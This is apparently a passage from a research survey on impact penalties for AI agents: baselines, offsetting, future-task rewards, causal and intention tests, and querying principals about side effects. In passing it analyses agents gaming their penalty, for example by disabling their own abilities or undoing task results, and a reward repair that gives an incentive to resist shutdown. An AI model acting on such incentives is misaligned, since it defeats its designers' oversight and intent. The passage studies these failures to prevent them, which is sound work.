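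Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. A designer always wants delayed effects to count against the agent. But the agent will prevent a delayed effect it has already set in motion only if the penalty leaves it some reason to undo its own actions.

Krakovna proposed two ways out. Both start from the initial inaction baseline, which encourages offsetting, and then try to protect the task effects.

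### Rewarding every state in which the task remains done

The first repair changes the task reward. In the original conveyor-belt test, the agent kept its 50 points even if the vase later broke. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the agent 1 point in every state where the vase is intact, or where it is off the belt, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier calculation, 17 steps remain after the rescue and the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step in which the vase is safe. If the agent leaves the vase alone, its total reward is now 17 × (1 − 0.1) = 15.3. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, the total is only 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the agent leaves the vase off the belt.

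In general, the agent leaves the vase safe if the reward for each step exceeds the penalty for that step. If the penalty rises to 2 per step, leaving the vase safe is worth −17 and putting it back is worth −3, so the agent destroys it again. Unlike when the reward was given only once, there is a safe range of penalty weights, but a designer still has to find it.

The repair also works in the door example. The agent is rewarded for being at the store, whether or not the door is open. The initial inaction baseline still penalizes a broken vase by 10, so the agent closes the door to avoid that penalty.

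Krakovna and colleagues defend the repair by arguing that the impact penalty should cover only what the agent should not do. The task reward already has to specify what the agent should do, and that includes which effects are part of the task. On AXRP, Krakovna called the original conveyor-belt reward badly designed and said she was less excited about the test than she had been. She also granted that the repair gives designers more work, and she was unsure whether they could specify all the good effects that follow from something like a cure for cancer.

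### Restarting the baseline at each reward

The second repair is for designers who can't write such a reward. Vika suggests keeping the single reward and, whenever the agent receives it, restarting the initial inaction baseline. The baseline then becomes what would happen if the agent did nothing from the state in which it earned the reward.

A reader's summary described the new baseline as the last rewarded state, and Krakovna corrected this in the comments, saying that the baseline is what would follow from that state if the agent did nothing. If the baseline were the rewarded state itself, it would amount to a starting-state baseline, and the agent would again try to stop other people from changing things.

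On the conveyor belt, the agent receives its 50 points when it removes the vase. The baseline then restarts with the vase safe beside the belt, where it would stay if the agent did nothing. Putting the vase back on the belt would now break something that is intact in the baseline, so the agent would be penalized and has no reason to do it.

The agent is rewarded only when it reaches the store. Until then, the baseline is a house with a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent closes the door and earns 19 rather than 10.

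The wind might also rise only after the agent has arrived. The vase is still intact when the baseline restarts, but the new baseline contains an open door, so the vase later breaks there too and the agent is not penalized. To catch this, Krakovna adds inaction rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and at the end of the episode. On arrival, the program compares what would happen in the real house with what would have happened if the agent had stayed at home, and the agent receives a penalty of 10 if it left the door open. This penalty can give the agent a reason to close the door because it comes after the agent has had a chance to do so. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent as soon as it opens the door.

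The repair depends on when rewards arrive, and Krakovna assumes that they are rare and that none are for intermediate steps. Designers often add such rewards, known as *shaping*, to help an agent learn. Suppose the agent also earns 1 point for getting out of the house. The door has to be open at that point, so when the program restarts the baseline and runs its rollouts, it deducts 10 points for the vase that the wind will break. The agent will then finish with 20 + 1 − 10 = 11 points if it leaves the door open and 10 if it closes it, so it leaves it open. If the agent received some reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline.

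Even a single reward can come too early for the agent to undo a side effect first. Suppose a robot climbs a ladder to change a light bulb and earns its reward when the light comes on. It can't put the ladder away before then because it is standing on it. The robot is penalized for the ladder when the baseline restarts, but the new baseline includes the ladder in the hall, so the robot has no reason to put it away afterwards. The method handles the front door correctly only because the agent can close the door before it reaches the store.

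On AXRP, Krakovna called restarting the baseline "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer about which baseline to use. The initial inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an agent works. After a year, it would describe a world where the agent had done nothing all that time, which may have little in common with the agent's actual surroundings.

The initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed, so the penalty isn't Markovian. Two identical states can carry different penalties if the agent reached them at different times, and standard reinforcement learning assumes that this doesn't happen. Vika offers two alternatives. The program can pick one state at random from the predicted future in which the agent does nothing and use it as the baseline throughout, which only requires predicting that future. Or it can calculate a single penalty at the start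 by simulating both the agent's policy and inaction for a random number of steps and comparing the results, which requires a complete model of the environment.

### Side effects as lost future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also argued that an agent should preserve its options because the principal will probably want other things done in the same place later. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing the room, it can't put flowers in that vase tomorrow. The broken vase would not matter if nobody were going to use the room again.

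The agent therefore plans as if an unknown second task will follow the present one, starting from whatever state the first task left behind. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach one goal state $g_i$. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $s$ to $g_i$ by the best route. The value of being in $s$ when task $i$ arrives is

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

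and the agent receives an extra reward in each state:

$$\text{extra reward in } s = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i V_i(s)\, F(i)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the future task will be task $i$. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely to be the goal. The weight β sets how much future tasks count against the present one. The factor $D$ is 1 if the present task ends in state $s$. Otherwise it is $1-\gamma$, which they interpret as the chance that the present task stops at any given step.

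The reset agent of Eysenbach and colleagues is a special case of this, in which the only possible future task is to return to the starting state. With many possible tasks, the agent can still lose the ability to complete some of them after its first irreversible action.

### A formal definition of interference

An agent that earns a reward for keeping future tasks possible has a reason to take food away from a hungry person, since nobody can do anything with food that someone has eaten. To state this problem exactly, Krakovna and colleagues fix a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward that the agent expects if it follows policy $\pi$ from the start. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

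$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to do anything except follow the baseline policy.

They illustrate the definition with two states, which we can read as food on the table (state 0) and food eaten (state 1). If the agent does nothing, the world moves from 0 to 1 and stays there. The agent can instead keep the world in state 0, from which it could still reach state 1 later. Leaving out the first step, which is the same in both cases, the two policies are worth

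$$\text{do nothing: } \gamma\beta F(1) \qquad \text{interfere: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

Interfering is worth more whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will leave the food alone only if a future task is at least 100 times as likely to require eaten food as uneaten food.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary *reference agent*. It starts the future task from the state that the world would have reached under the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the value of the task becomes

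$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}\right]$$

Suppose the future task is to put flowers in the vase, and the reference agent needs five steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most the real agent can get is $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$, even if it is only three steps away. It gets 0.923 if it needs eight steps and nothing if it has broken the vase. If the task instead requires food that someone would have eaten anyway, the reference agent never reaches the goal, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food.

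In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, this removes every interference incentive. The value of a future task depends on the larger of the two step counts, which is never less than the reference agent's, so the value can't exceed $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent and receives exactly that value. Since no other policy can receive more at any step, no other policy can receive a higher total.

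In such a world, the method also creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline and a penalty for decreases only. That combination made the agent put the vase back on the belt. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent with no task, and the agent in the belt example had already collected a reward. Krakovna and colleagues accept the incentive and rely on the task reward to cancel it.

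The guarantee fails when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a room with a vase that a visitor knocks over 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing its effects with an average over both possibilities gives the wrong incentives, so the program would need to know which one was going to happen. In a simulation, it can replay the same random numbers, but the researchers did not know how to do this outside a simulation.

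On AXRP, Filan pointed out another gap in the definition. It specifies which policy should be best when the agent has no task, but it doesn't rank the other policies, and an agent with a task has to choose among those. Krakovna said she had thought about this but hadn't got very far.

### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. Sushi and Box were similar to the earlier versions. In Vase, which is different from the conveyor-belt test of the same name, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent should walk around it. In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places it can't move them out of.

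They compared agents with no auxiliary reward, with a reward for being able to return to the start, and with the future-task reward. Some future-task agents calculated values exactly, using a sample of 10 possible future tasks, while others estimated them with a neural network. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in Sushi and side effects in the other worlds, over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

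| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

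Collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears. An agent whose auxiliary reward depended only on being able to return to the starting state therefore lost that reward when it collected the first coin, and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent went around the boxes because some possible future tasks involved moving them.

Adding the reference agent reduced interference in Sushi from 1 to 0 with exact values and from 0.64 to 0.05 with the network. It made no difference in the other worlds. The network was less reliable than exact calculation. In the world with three coins, it still caused about one side effect per episode, but exact calculation ran out of memory there, so only an approximation was possible.

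The weight β was chosen more realistically in these tests than in the 2018 experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it when using the network. A designer could follow this rule without knowing which side effects to look for. When the agents estimated what would happen by default from their own experience of doing nothing, the results were similar to those with a perfect simulator of inaction.

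The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues initially worried that it used only grid worlds and relied on simple rewards and determinism. They agreed to accept it after the researchers proposed changes.

Offsetting was not desirable in any of the five worlds tested. In each, the agent could avoid the side effect by taking a better route, without having to make a change and then reverse it. Krakovna and colleagues did not test either repair on the belt or run an agent that ought to close a door. The door appears in the paper only as a diagram with an argument, and the appendix that discusses wanted and unwanted offsetting reports no experiments.

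The stepwise penalty follows from the definitions, so the main point about the door doesn't need an experiment. The repairs are more uncertain because they depend on whether designers can write suitable rewards, and two invented examples provide little evidence about that.

### Giving up abilities to reduce the penalty

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection to the stepwise baseline. He argued that it makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning the agent would accept a loss to restrict what it can do later.

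In a small example of the problem, a robot earns its reward by walking down a corridor to a blue button. The designer measures impact by attainable utility, and the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button beside the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being able to press the red button in $n$ steps is worth $0.9^n$. The robot starts six steps from the red button, passes within one step of it, and ends six steps away on the other side.

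The value of the auxiliary goal rises from 0.53 to 0.90 on the way and falls back to 0.53. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for each change, and the penalties add up to about 0.74.

Suppose the robot can switch off the arm it would use to press the red button, and the arm takes six steps to restart. The robot can walk while it waits, so from anywhere in the corridor it needs exactly six steps to press the button. The value of the auxiliary goal therefore stays at 0.53 for the whole walk, and the robot receives no penalty. The robot would give up some task reward to be able to switch off the arm, even though it never intended to press the red button.

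Armstrong mentions only the stepwise baseline in his comment, but the argument also applies to the other two, as he concluded. In the corridor, both the starting-state and the initial inaction baselines compare the robot with one that is still six steps from the red button. The robot is therefore penalized at every step for being closer, for a total of about 1.69, and it can again reduce this to zero by switching off its arm. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer the initial inaction baseline.

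The incentive comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility and relative reachability both depend on the best the agent could do from a given state, so the agent can change its measured impact by changing its own abilities. A penalty that only counted broken objects would not give the robot a reason to switch off its arm.

An agent with a reason to cancel measured effects may not do so in the way its designer wants. After the agent opens a door, the designer wants it to cancel the measured effect by closing the door, but the agent may have an easier way to cancel it that leaves the door open.

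### A pedestrian and a pigeon

In Armstrong's red light example, a pedestrian's death would be terrible, but a pigeon flying off the road would be fine. He also concluded from this that an impact penalty needs more *semantic structure*, meaning information about what things are and why they matter to people.

Krakovna disagreed that the example showed this. In her view, the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set in motion, whether a pedestrian's death or a pigeon's flight, and the deviation measure determines how strong that reason is. Killing a pedestrian removes many more options than making a pigeon fly, so relative reachability and attainable utility would penalize the killing much more heavily, without any explicit information about people or birds.

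Another commenter, Koen Holtman, tested this with a harder choice, in which an agent has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how these lives compare, and he doubted that a formula for lost options could reproduce them.

Turner replied that impact penalties have two purposes. One is to stop a very capable agent from seizing power, and he thought a clean solution to that would not need semantic structure. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, and he thought that would eventually need semantic structure. Whether cats matter more than pigeons depends on people's values, and some effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too remote to change the agent's options.

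Krakovna then clarified that she wanted to keep semantic structure to a minimum but did not expect to avoid it entirely. An agent might learn some of it from how people have arranged the world, as RLSP does, and use it to give certain states more weight. Holtman answered that even a simple signal can bring in a lot of human judgement. If an agent measures bad impact by whether its owner presses a dislike button, the signal is a single bit, but the owner's decision to press it depends on everything they know about what matters.

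By the time of her AXRP interview, Krakovna thought an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned an example from Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss may matter a great deal if the water was special in some way. The agent can't tell which is the case from the size of the physical effect. Krakovna still saw a use for a separate penalty that included information about preferences, because people might find it easier to understand than a single learned reward covering everything.

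Weights on states could also help with offsetting, at least in small examples. Under relative reachability with discounting and a penalty only for decreases, the agent put the rescued vase back because states with a broken vase had become slightly harder to reach. Giving those states zero weight removes this penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. States with an intact vase keep their weight, so the agent still has a reason to close the front door before the wind rises. But if the measure counts absolute changes in reachability, a large weight on states with an intact vase increases the agent's penalty for having saved the vase, which strengthens its incentive to put the vase back.

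## Telling the purpose of a task from its means, 2020–2023

By the end of 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had a rule for offsetting, which was that an agent should reverse the means of a task and leave its results. They did not have a penalty that implemented this rule. In their 2021 review of impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and asked for a new baseline that would allow only the wanted kind.

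### Problems with rewarding the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues had suggested rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this.

One problem is that the reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. The reward has to exceed the penalty for the task's own effects, and a designer who doesn't know the exact penalty will probably leave a margin. If the penalty is 2 points per step and the reward is 10, the agent gains by staying in the finished state even if that state also does harm penalized at up to 8 points per step. This matters only when the harm is inseparable from the result. A robot that has changed a light bulb can put the ladder away and keep the light on, so it still reduces its penalty by tidying up.

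Many tasks also have no finished state. A robot that tidies a busy office earns a little reward for each thing it puts away, and the office never stays tidy. If the designer instead rewarded the robot for every object that stayed in place, the robot would have a reason to stop people from using them.

The repair can also make an agent resist being switched off. An agent that receives a single reward has nothing more to lose once it has collected it. In the conveyor-belt example, the repaired reward gives the agent 1 point per step and the penalty subtracts 0.1 per step, so an agent switched off ten steps early loses 9 points. The designer could perhaps avoid this by also crediting the agent for the safe vase after shutdown, but Lindner and colleagues don't discuss this option.

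They also criticised inaction rollouts, the simulations in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing, because an agent that jumps in such a simulation can't prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggested letting the simulated agent continue with its own plan instead. In the front-door example, the agent gained 20 points for the trip and lost 10 for a broken vase and 1 for closing the door. If it planned to close the door, it would lose nothing for opening it, since the vase would survive in the simulation, and it would finish with 19 points instead of 9. But once outside, it could avoid losing the point by leaving the door open, because the stepwise baseline would by then already include an open door and a broken vase. The suggestion therefore works only if the agent has to keep to the simulated plan.

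### A causal test

Lindner and colleagues proposed a test for tasks whose aim is to reach a goal state. It uses a causal graph, which has a node for each relevant fact about the world and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, called its *children*. Under this test, the agent must not interfere with the goal's children, but it may offset anything else.

For the errand, a simple graph has two branches:

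$$\text{door open} \rightarrow \text{agent at the shop} \rightarrow \text{agent can buy milk}$$

$$\text{door open} \rightarrow \text{wind in the house} \rightarrow \text{vase broken}$$

The goal is "agent at the shop". The open door is a cause of the goal, and the wind and the broken vase are effects of the open door. None of these is an effect of the goal, so the agent may close the door.

For the conveyor belt, the graph is a single chain:

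$$\text{agent lifts vase} \rightarrow \text{vase off the belt} \rightarrow \text{vase intact} \rightarrow \text{flowers in the vase}$$

Here the goal is "vase off the belt" and the vase's survival is its child, so the agent has to leave the vase safe. The test gives the right answer in both cases. Taken literally, though, it would allow the agent to throw away the flowers, which are a grandchild of the goal. The test should therefore cover everything downstream of the goal, however many arrows away.

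Lindner and colleagues give no formula for the new baseline. One way to write it is to use different baselines for different parts of the world. Let $t_G$ be the time at which the agent reaches the goal, and let $D$ contain the goal and everything downstream of it. As before, a superscript $(k)$ means that the agent acts normally until time $k$ and then does nothing. Once the agent has reached the goal, the baseline for a fact $x$ is

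$$b_t(x) = \begin{cases} x_t^{(t_G)} & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D \\ x_t^{(0)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent then loses points for disturbing the results of the task and for failing to clean up after the means. The earlier proposal restarted the baseline for the whole world at each reward, so the robot with the light bulb had no reason to put its ladder away. This one restarts the baseline for only part of the world. The ladder keeps its original baseline because it is a cause of the light coming on in the causal graph, so the robot loses points until it has put the ladder back.

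The test needs a causal graph of the task, which somebody has to supply or the agent has to learn. Lindner and colleagues ran no experiments with the test, and they left open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward at many times. They thought causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and rewards to the graph, might provide the mathematics.

The answer also depends on how the designer words the goal. Suppose a robot making tea has the goal "tea is made". Taking the cup out of the cupboard was a means to this goal, so the test allows the robot to put the full cup back. If the goal is "tea is on the table", putting the cup back would undo the goal, so the test forbids it.

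### A dam that floods a field

Achieving a goal can also cause harm. Suppose a village asks an agent to build a dam so that it will have water in the dry season, and the lake behind the dam floods a neighbour's field. The village would want the agent to drain the field or pay for the lost crop.

$$\text{dam finished} \rightarrow \text{lake fills} \rightarrow \text{village has water}$$

$$\text{dam finished} \rightarrow \text{lake fills} \rightarrow \text{field floods}$$

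The agent may fill in the temporary channel it dug to divert the river during construction, because the channel was a means. But the flood, like the village's water, is downstream of the goal, so under the causal test the agent may not drain the field. The flood and the water supply have the same direct cause, so no rule based only on the arrows can separate them, and the agent needs to know why the village wanted a dam.

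In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that can express this. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to burn the garage if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

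Ward and colleagues define this for the one who acts, but we can also apply it to a principal who makes a request. The village wouldn't order a dam if it were certain to have water without one, so the water is part of its purpose. It would still want the dam for water if the field were certain to flood anyway, so the flood isn't part of the purpose.

This test can't replace the causal one, because it also counts the means as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and intends every necessary step, including getting the beans and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. If one of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it. By the same reasoning, an agent on its way to the shop intends the front door to be open. The agent needs both tests:

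| Effect | Downstream of the goal? | Does the principal intend it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door open | No | Only as a means | Offset it |
| River diverted during construction | No | Only as a means | Offset it |
| Rescued vase intact | Yes | Yes | Leave it |
| Village has water | Yes | Yes | Leave it |
| Neighbour's field flooded | Yes | No | Offset it |

People often have several reasons for a request, which makes their intentions harder to establish. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, but no single reason would be enough. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make not giving just as good if those outcomes were guaranteed anyway. That set doesn't include the newsletter Alice also receives from the charity. Similarly, if the village wants electricity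 as well as water, it might still order the dam when its water supply is secure. An agent that considered only the water would wrongly conclude that it was not part of the purpose, so the agent has to consider combinations of effects. Ten effects have 1,023 possible combinations.

According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the law counts an extremely likely by-product of an intended result as intended, even if nobody desired it. This is called *oblique intent*. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends to kill the passengers. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines this formally, requiring the by-product to follow almost certainly from the agent's policy or from a result the agent intends.

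If the flood was almost certain, the village intended it obliquely. An agent that used this broader legal definition instead of Ward and colleagues' would try to preserve the flood as well as the water. The legal definition is more useful for deciding who owes the neighbour something, because under it the village cannot disown a flood it could foresee.

### The size of an effect and its value

A principal can also welcome an effect without having intended it. The new lake might attract birds that the villagers enjoy. They didn't order the dam for the birds, so an agent applying the two tests together would drive the birds away. The agent has to know whether an unintended effect is good or bad before deciding whether to offset it.

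An ordinary impact penalty can't provide this information, because it measures only the size of a change. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, suppose two reactions each make product worth 50 points, but one releases 1 kg of toxic waste and the other 100 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of β points per kilogram, the toxic reaction scores $50 - \beta$ and the harmless one $50 - 100\beta$. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive β, and the plant shuts down once β exceeds 50 because both scores are then negative.

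The same plant might discover a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. Lindner and colleagues think it should then capture the gas, but an impact penalty discourages this. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, the plant is penalized $20\beta$ for capturing 20 kg. Under the initial inaction baseline, a plant that had already captured the gas would even have a reason to release it again. Lindner and colleagues grant that very good surprises may be unlikely but don't think designers should ignore them.

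Lindner and colleagues suggest including the value of each effect in the deviation measure. The general formula that covers relative reachability and attainable utility adds up differences in value, so a designer could give toxic waste a heavy weight and oxygen none. But the plant in their example has many possible reactions that nobody knows about yet, and the designer can't assign a weight to an unforeseen waste product. They concede that this approach brings back the risk of misspecifying the reward.

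In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a penalty does not account for value. They based a set of grid worlds on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 for each step. In the two simplest worlds, the agent can smash a vat that blocks the shortest path. The vat is empty in one world and has a person trapped inside in the other.

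Tong and colleagues compared the task reward alone with versions that added an impact penalty, an empathy reward or both. The agent calculates the empathy reward by imagining itself in the other person's place to estimate their situation. It can't leave a vat it has entered, so it can learn from experience what being trapped is like. The table gives averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Reward | Empty vat left intact | Trapped person rescued |
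|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Task and impact penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 100% |
| Task, impact penalty and empathy | 99.2% | 99.8% |

With the task reward alone, the agent rescued the person only when the person's vat was in its way. The penalty protected the empty vat but also stopped almost every rescue, because it treated both vats alike. The agent spared the empty vat and smashed the occupied one only when it had separate information that being trapped is bad for someone.

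The combination's benefit was less clear in a harder layout, where the agent could avoid smashing an extra vat by taking a detour. The agent left 51.9% of the vats intact with the penalty and 56.1% without it, so those averages provide no evidence that the penalty prevented unnecessary damage.

Naiff and Goel respond differently to the gap between size and value. They propose measuring impact separately from value and treating it like investment risk, so a large impact is acceptable if the expected benefit is large and fairly certain. Their example is an AI that could restrain someone it believes might commit a crime. The AI should refrain, because the impact is high while the value is debatable and perhaps only slightly positive. Measuring size this way helps an agent decide whether to act. It helps less in deciding whether to reverse an action afterwards, because reversing a large change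 is itself a large change.

### What happens to things the goal leaves out

A theoretical argument still supports penalizing all change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that leaving things out of a goal can cause an extreme loss, and that holding those things constant prevents it.

In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The person's utility is $U(s)$, where $s$ lists the amount of each attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ rises as any attribute rises. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot receives a stated goal that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes and pursues it as far as possible.

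The first theorem states that if the robot eventually settles in one state, every attribute omitted from the stated goal ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to improve something in the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The stated goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with the values in the first row below, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system moves resources evenly from the two omitted attributes to the two stated ones:

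| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system first makes things better for the designers, then worse than they were at the start. An early test would have made the stated goal look good.

The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. A second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing the stated goal to its limit will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The requirement is met, for example,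 when each further gain in an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, provided the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint and always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

Holding the omitted attributes constant removes the problem. Write $s_{\mathcal{J}}$ for the stated attributes and $s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}$ for the starting values of the omitted ones, and let the stated goal be

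$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal{J}},\, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}\big)$$

As long as the omitted attributes keep their starting values, the stated goal equals the person's true utility, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. This assumes that a robot can keep many things constant that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

This protection can also prevent improvements. If the recommendation system has to keep diversity and well-being at 7, it has no resources left to raise the sum of revenue and engagement, and utility stays at 16 instead of reaching 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can reach the best possible state if the person keeps revising which attributes the robot may trade against each other, but the person then has to know at each stage which attributes matter most and least to them.

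The result also gives limited guidance on offsetting. The robot must keep the omitted attributes constant at every moment, so if the safety of the house is one of them, it can't open the front door even briefly. The equation requires only that the final values match the starting ones, which would allow the robot to open the door and close it again. But the rule also forbids welcome changes, such as capturing carbon dioxide when nobody has mentioned it. Because only the robot can change anything in the model, the model can't represent a vase that will break if the robot does nothing.

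### Undoing that comes too late

Naiff and Goel think that a short-term incentive to offset is often desirable, as with the front door, and that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it happens soon after the change. But reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to reverse old changes as well as recent ones.

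Naiff and Goel compromise by using a limited window. The agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps, and the program compares the result with doing nothing for the same $\tau$ steps. A one-step window gives the stepwise baseline, and a window that lasts the whole episode gives the initial inaction baseline. With a window between these lengths, an agent that opens a door can have a reason to close it soon afterwards, but it has no reason to dismantle something it built last year. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that unwanted offsetting can still occur within the window and that the program misses delayed effects that appear after the window ends.

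The rescued vase is an exception to the idea that early offsetting does little harm. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt immediately, nobody has come to rely on it yet, but the vase breaks a few steps later. Timing therefore helps an agent judge the harm to people who have adapted to a change, but not whether the change was part of the task.

It also matters more for undoing an effect than for compensating someone. Ten years after the village built its dam, people may have houses on the lake's shore and farms that use its water. Draining the lake would harm them, but the agent could still pay the neighbour for the field.

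People can come to depend on a change even if it was only a means to an end. Suppose an agent renames a shared folder to get a program to run. If it restores the old name a minute later, probably nobody will notice. But after a month, colleagues may have saved links to the new name, and restoring the old one would break them. The agent's record of its own actions would include the renaming, but not who now relies on the new name.

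## Asking people which side effects they mind, up to 2022

Before acting, an agent can ask its principal which side effects would be unwelcome. If it has already renamed a shared folder, it can ask colleagues whether they now rely on the new name. From the answers, the agent learns what people value, which impact penalties leave out, and it doesn't have to rely on evidence that people happen to have left in their surroundings. But a task may have dozens of side effects, and few principals will answer a question about each.

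### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out how an agent can choose a few good questions to ask its principal. They describe the world by features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent may change *free* features but must never change *locked* ones. The rest are *unknown*, which means the principal has a view on whether the agent may change them, but the agent doesn't know that view. The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the principal says it can be changed.

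Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in state $s$. The agent looks for the plan that maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to $x(s,a) = 0$ in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. There is no penalty weight to tune, because no amount of task reward can justify a forbidden change.

In their illustration, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. On two other routes, the robot moves a box that might contain something fragile and then opens an inner door. The slowest route avoids the boxes but still goes through the door. The robot would never have a reason to touch the building's third box or its other door, so asking about them would waste a question.

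To find the features worth asking about, the program first plans as if it may change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the best plan changes. It then forbids changes to various combinations of those features and plans again, until no new features turn up. Here it finds the carpet, the inner door and two boxes. These four features have 16 combinations, but the program can skip 11 of them because plans it has already found cover them.

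### Choosing the question

Suppose the agent may interrupt the principal once and ask about $k$ features. Let $K$ be the features it asks about and $F$ the unknown features that the principal would in fact allow it to change. Write $u(K, F)$ for the value of the best plan that changes no unknown feature outside $K \cap F$, since the agent may change only what it has asked about and received permission for. The *maximum regret* of a question is the most the agent could lose by asking it instead of a different one:

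$$\text{MR}(K) = \max_{K',\, F} \big[u(K', F) - u(K, F)\big]$$

The agent asks the question for which this number is smallest, which is why the method is called *minimax regret*.

For example, suppose plan A dirties the carpet and has a cost of 2, plan B leaves a door open and has a cost of 3, and a plan that does neither has a cost of 10. The agent may ask about one feature. The table shows the cost of the plan it then follows.

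| What the principal would allow | Cost after asking about the carpet | Cost after asking about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| Dirty carpet only | 2 | 10 |
| Open door only | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

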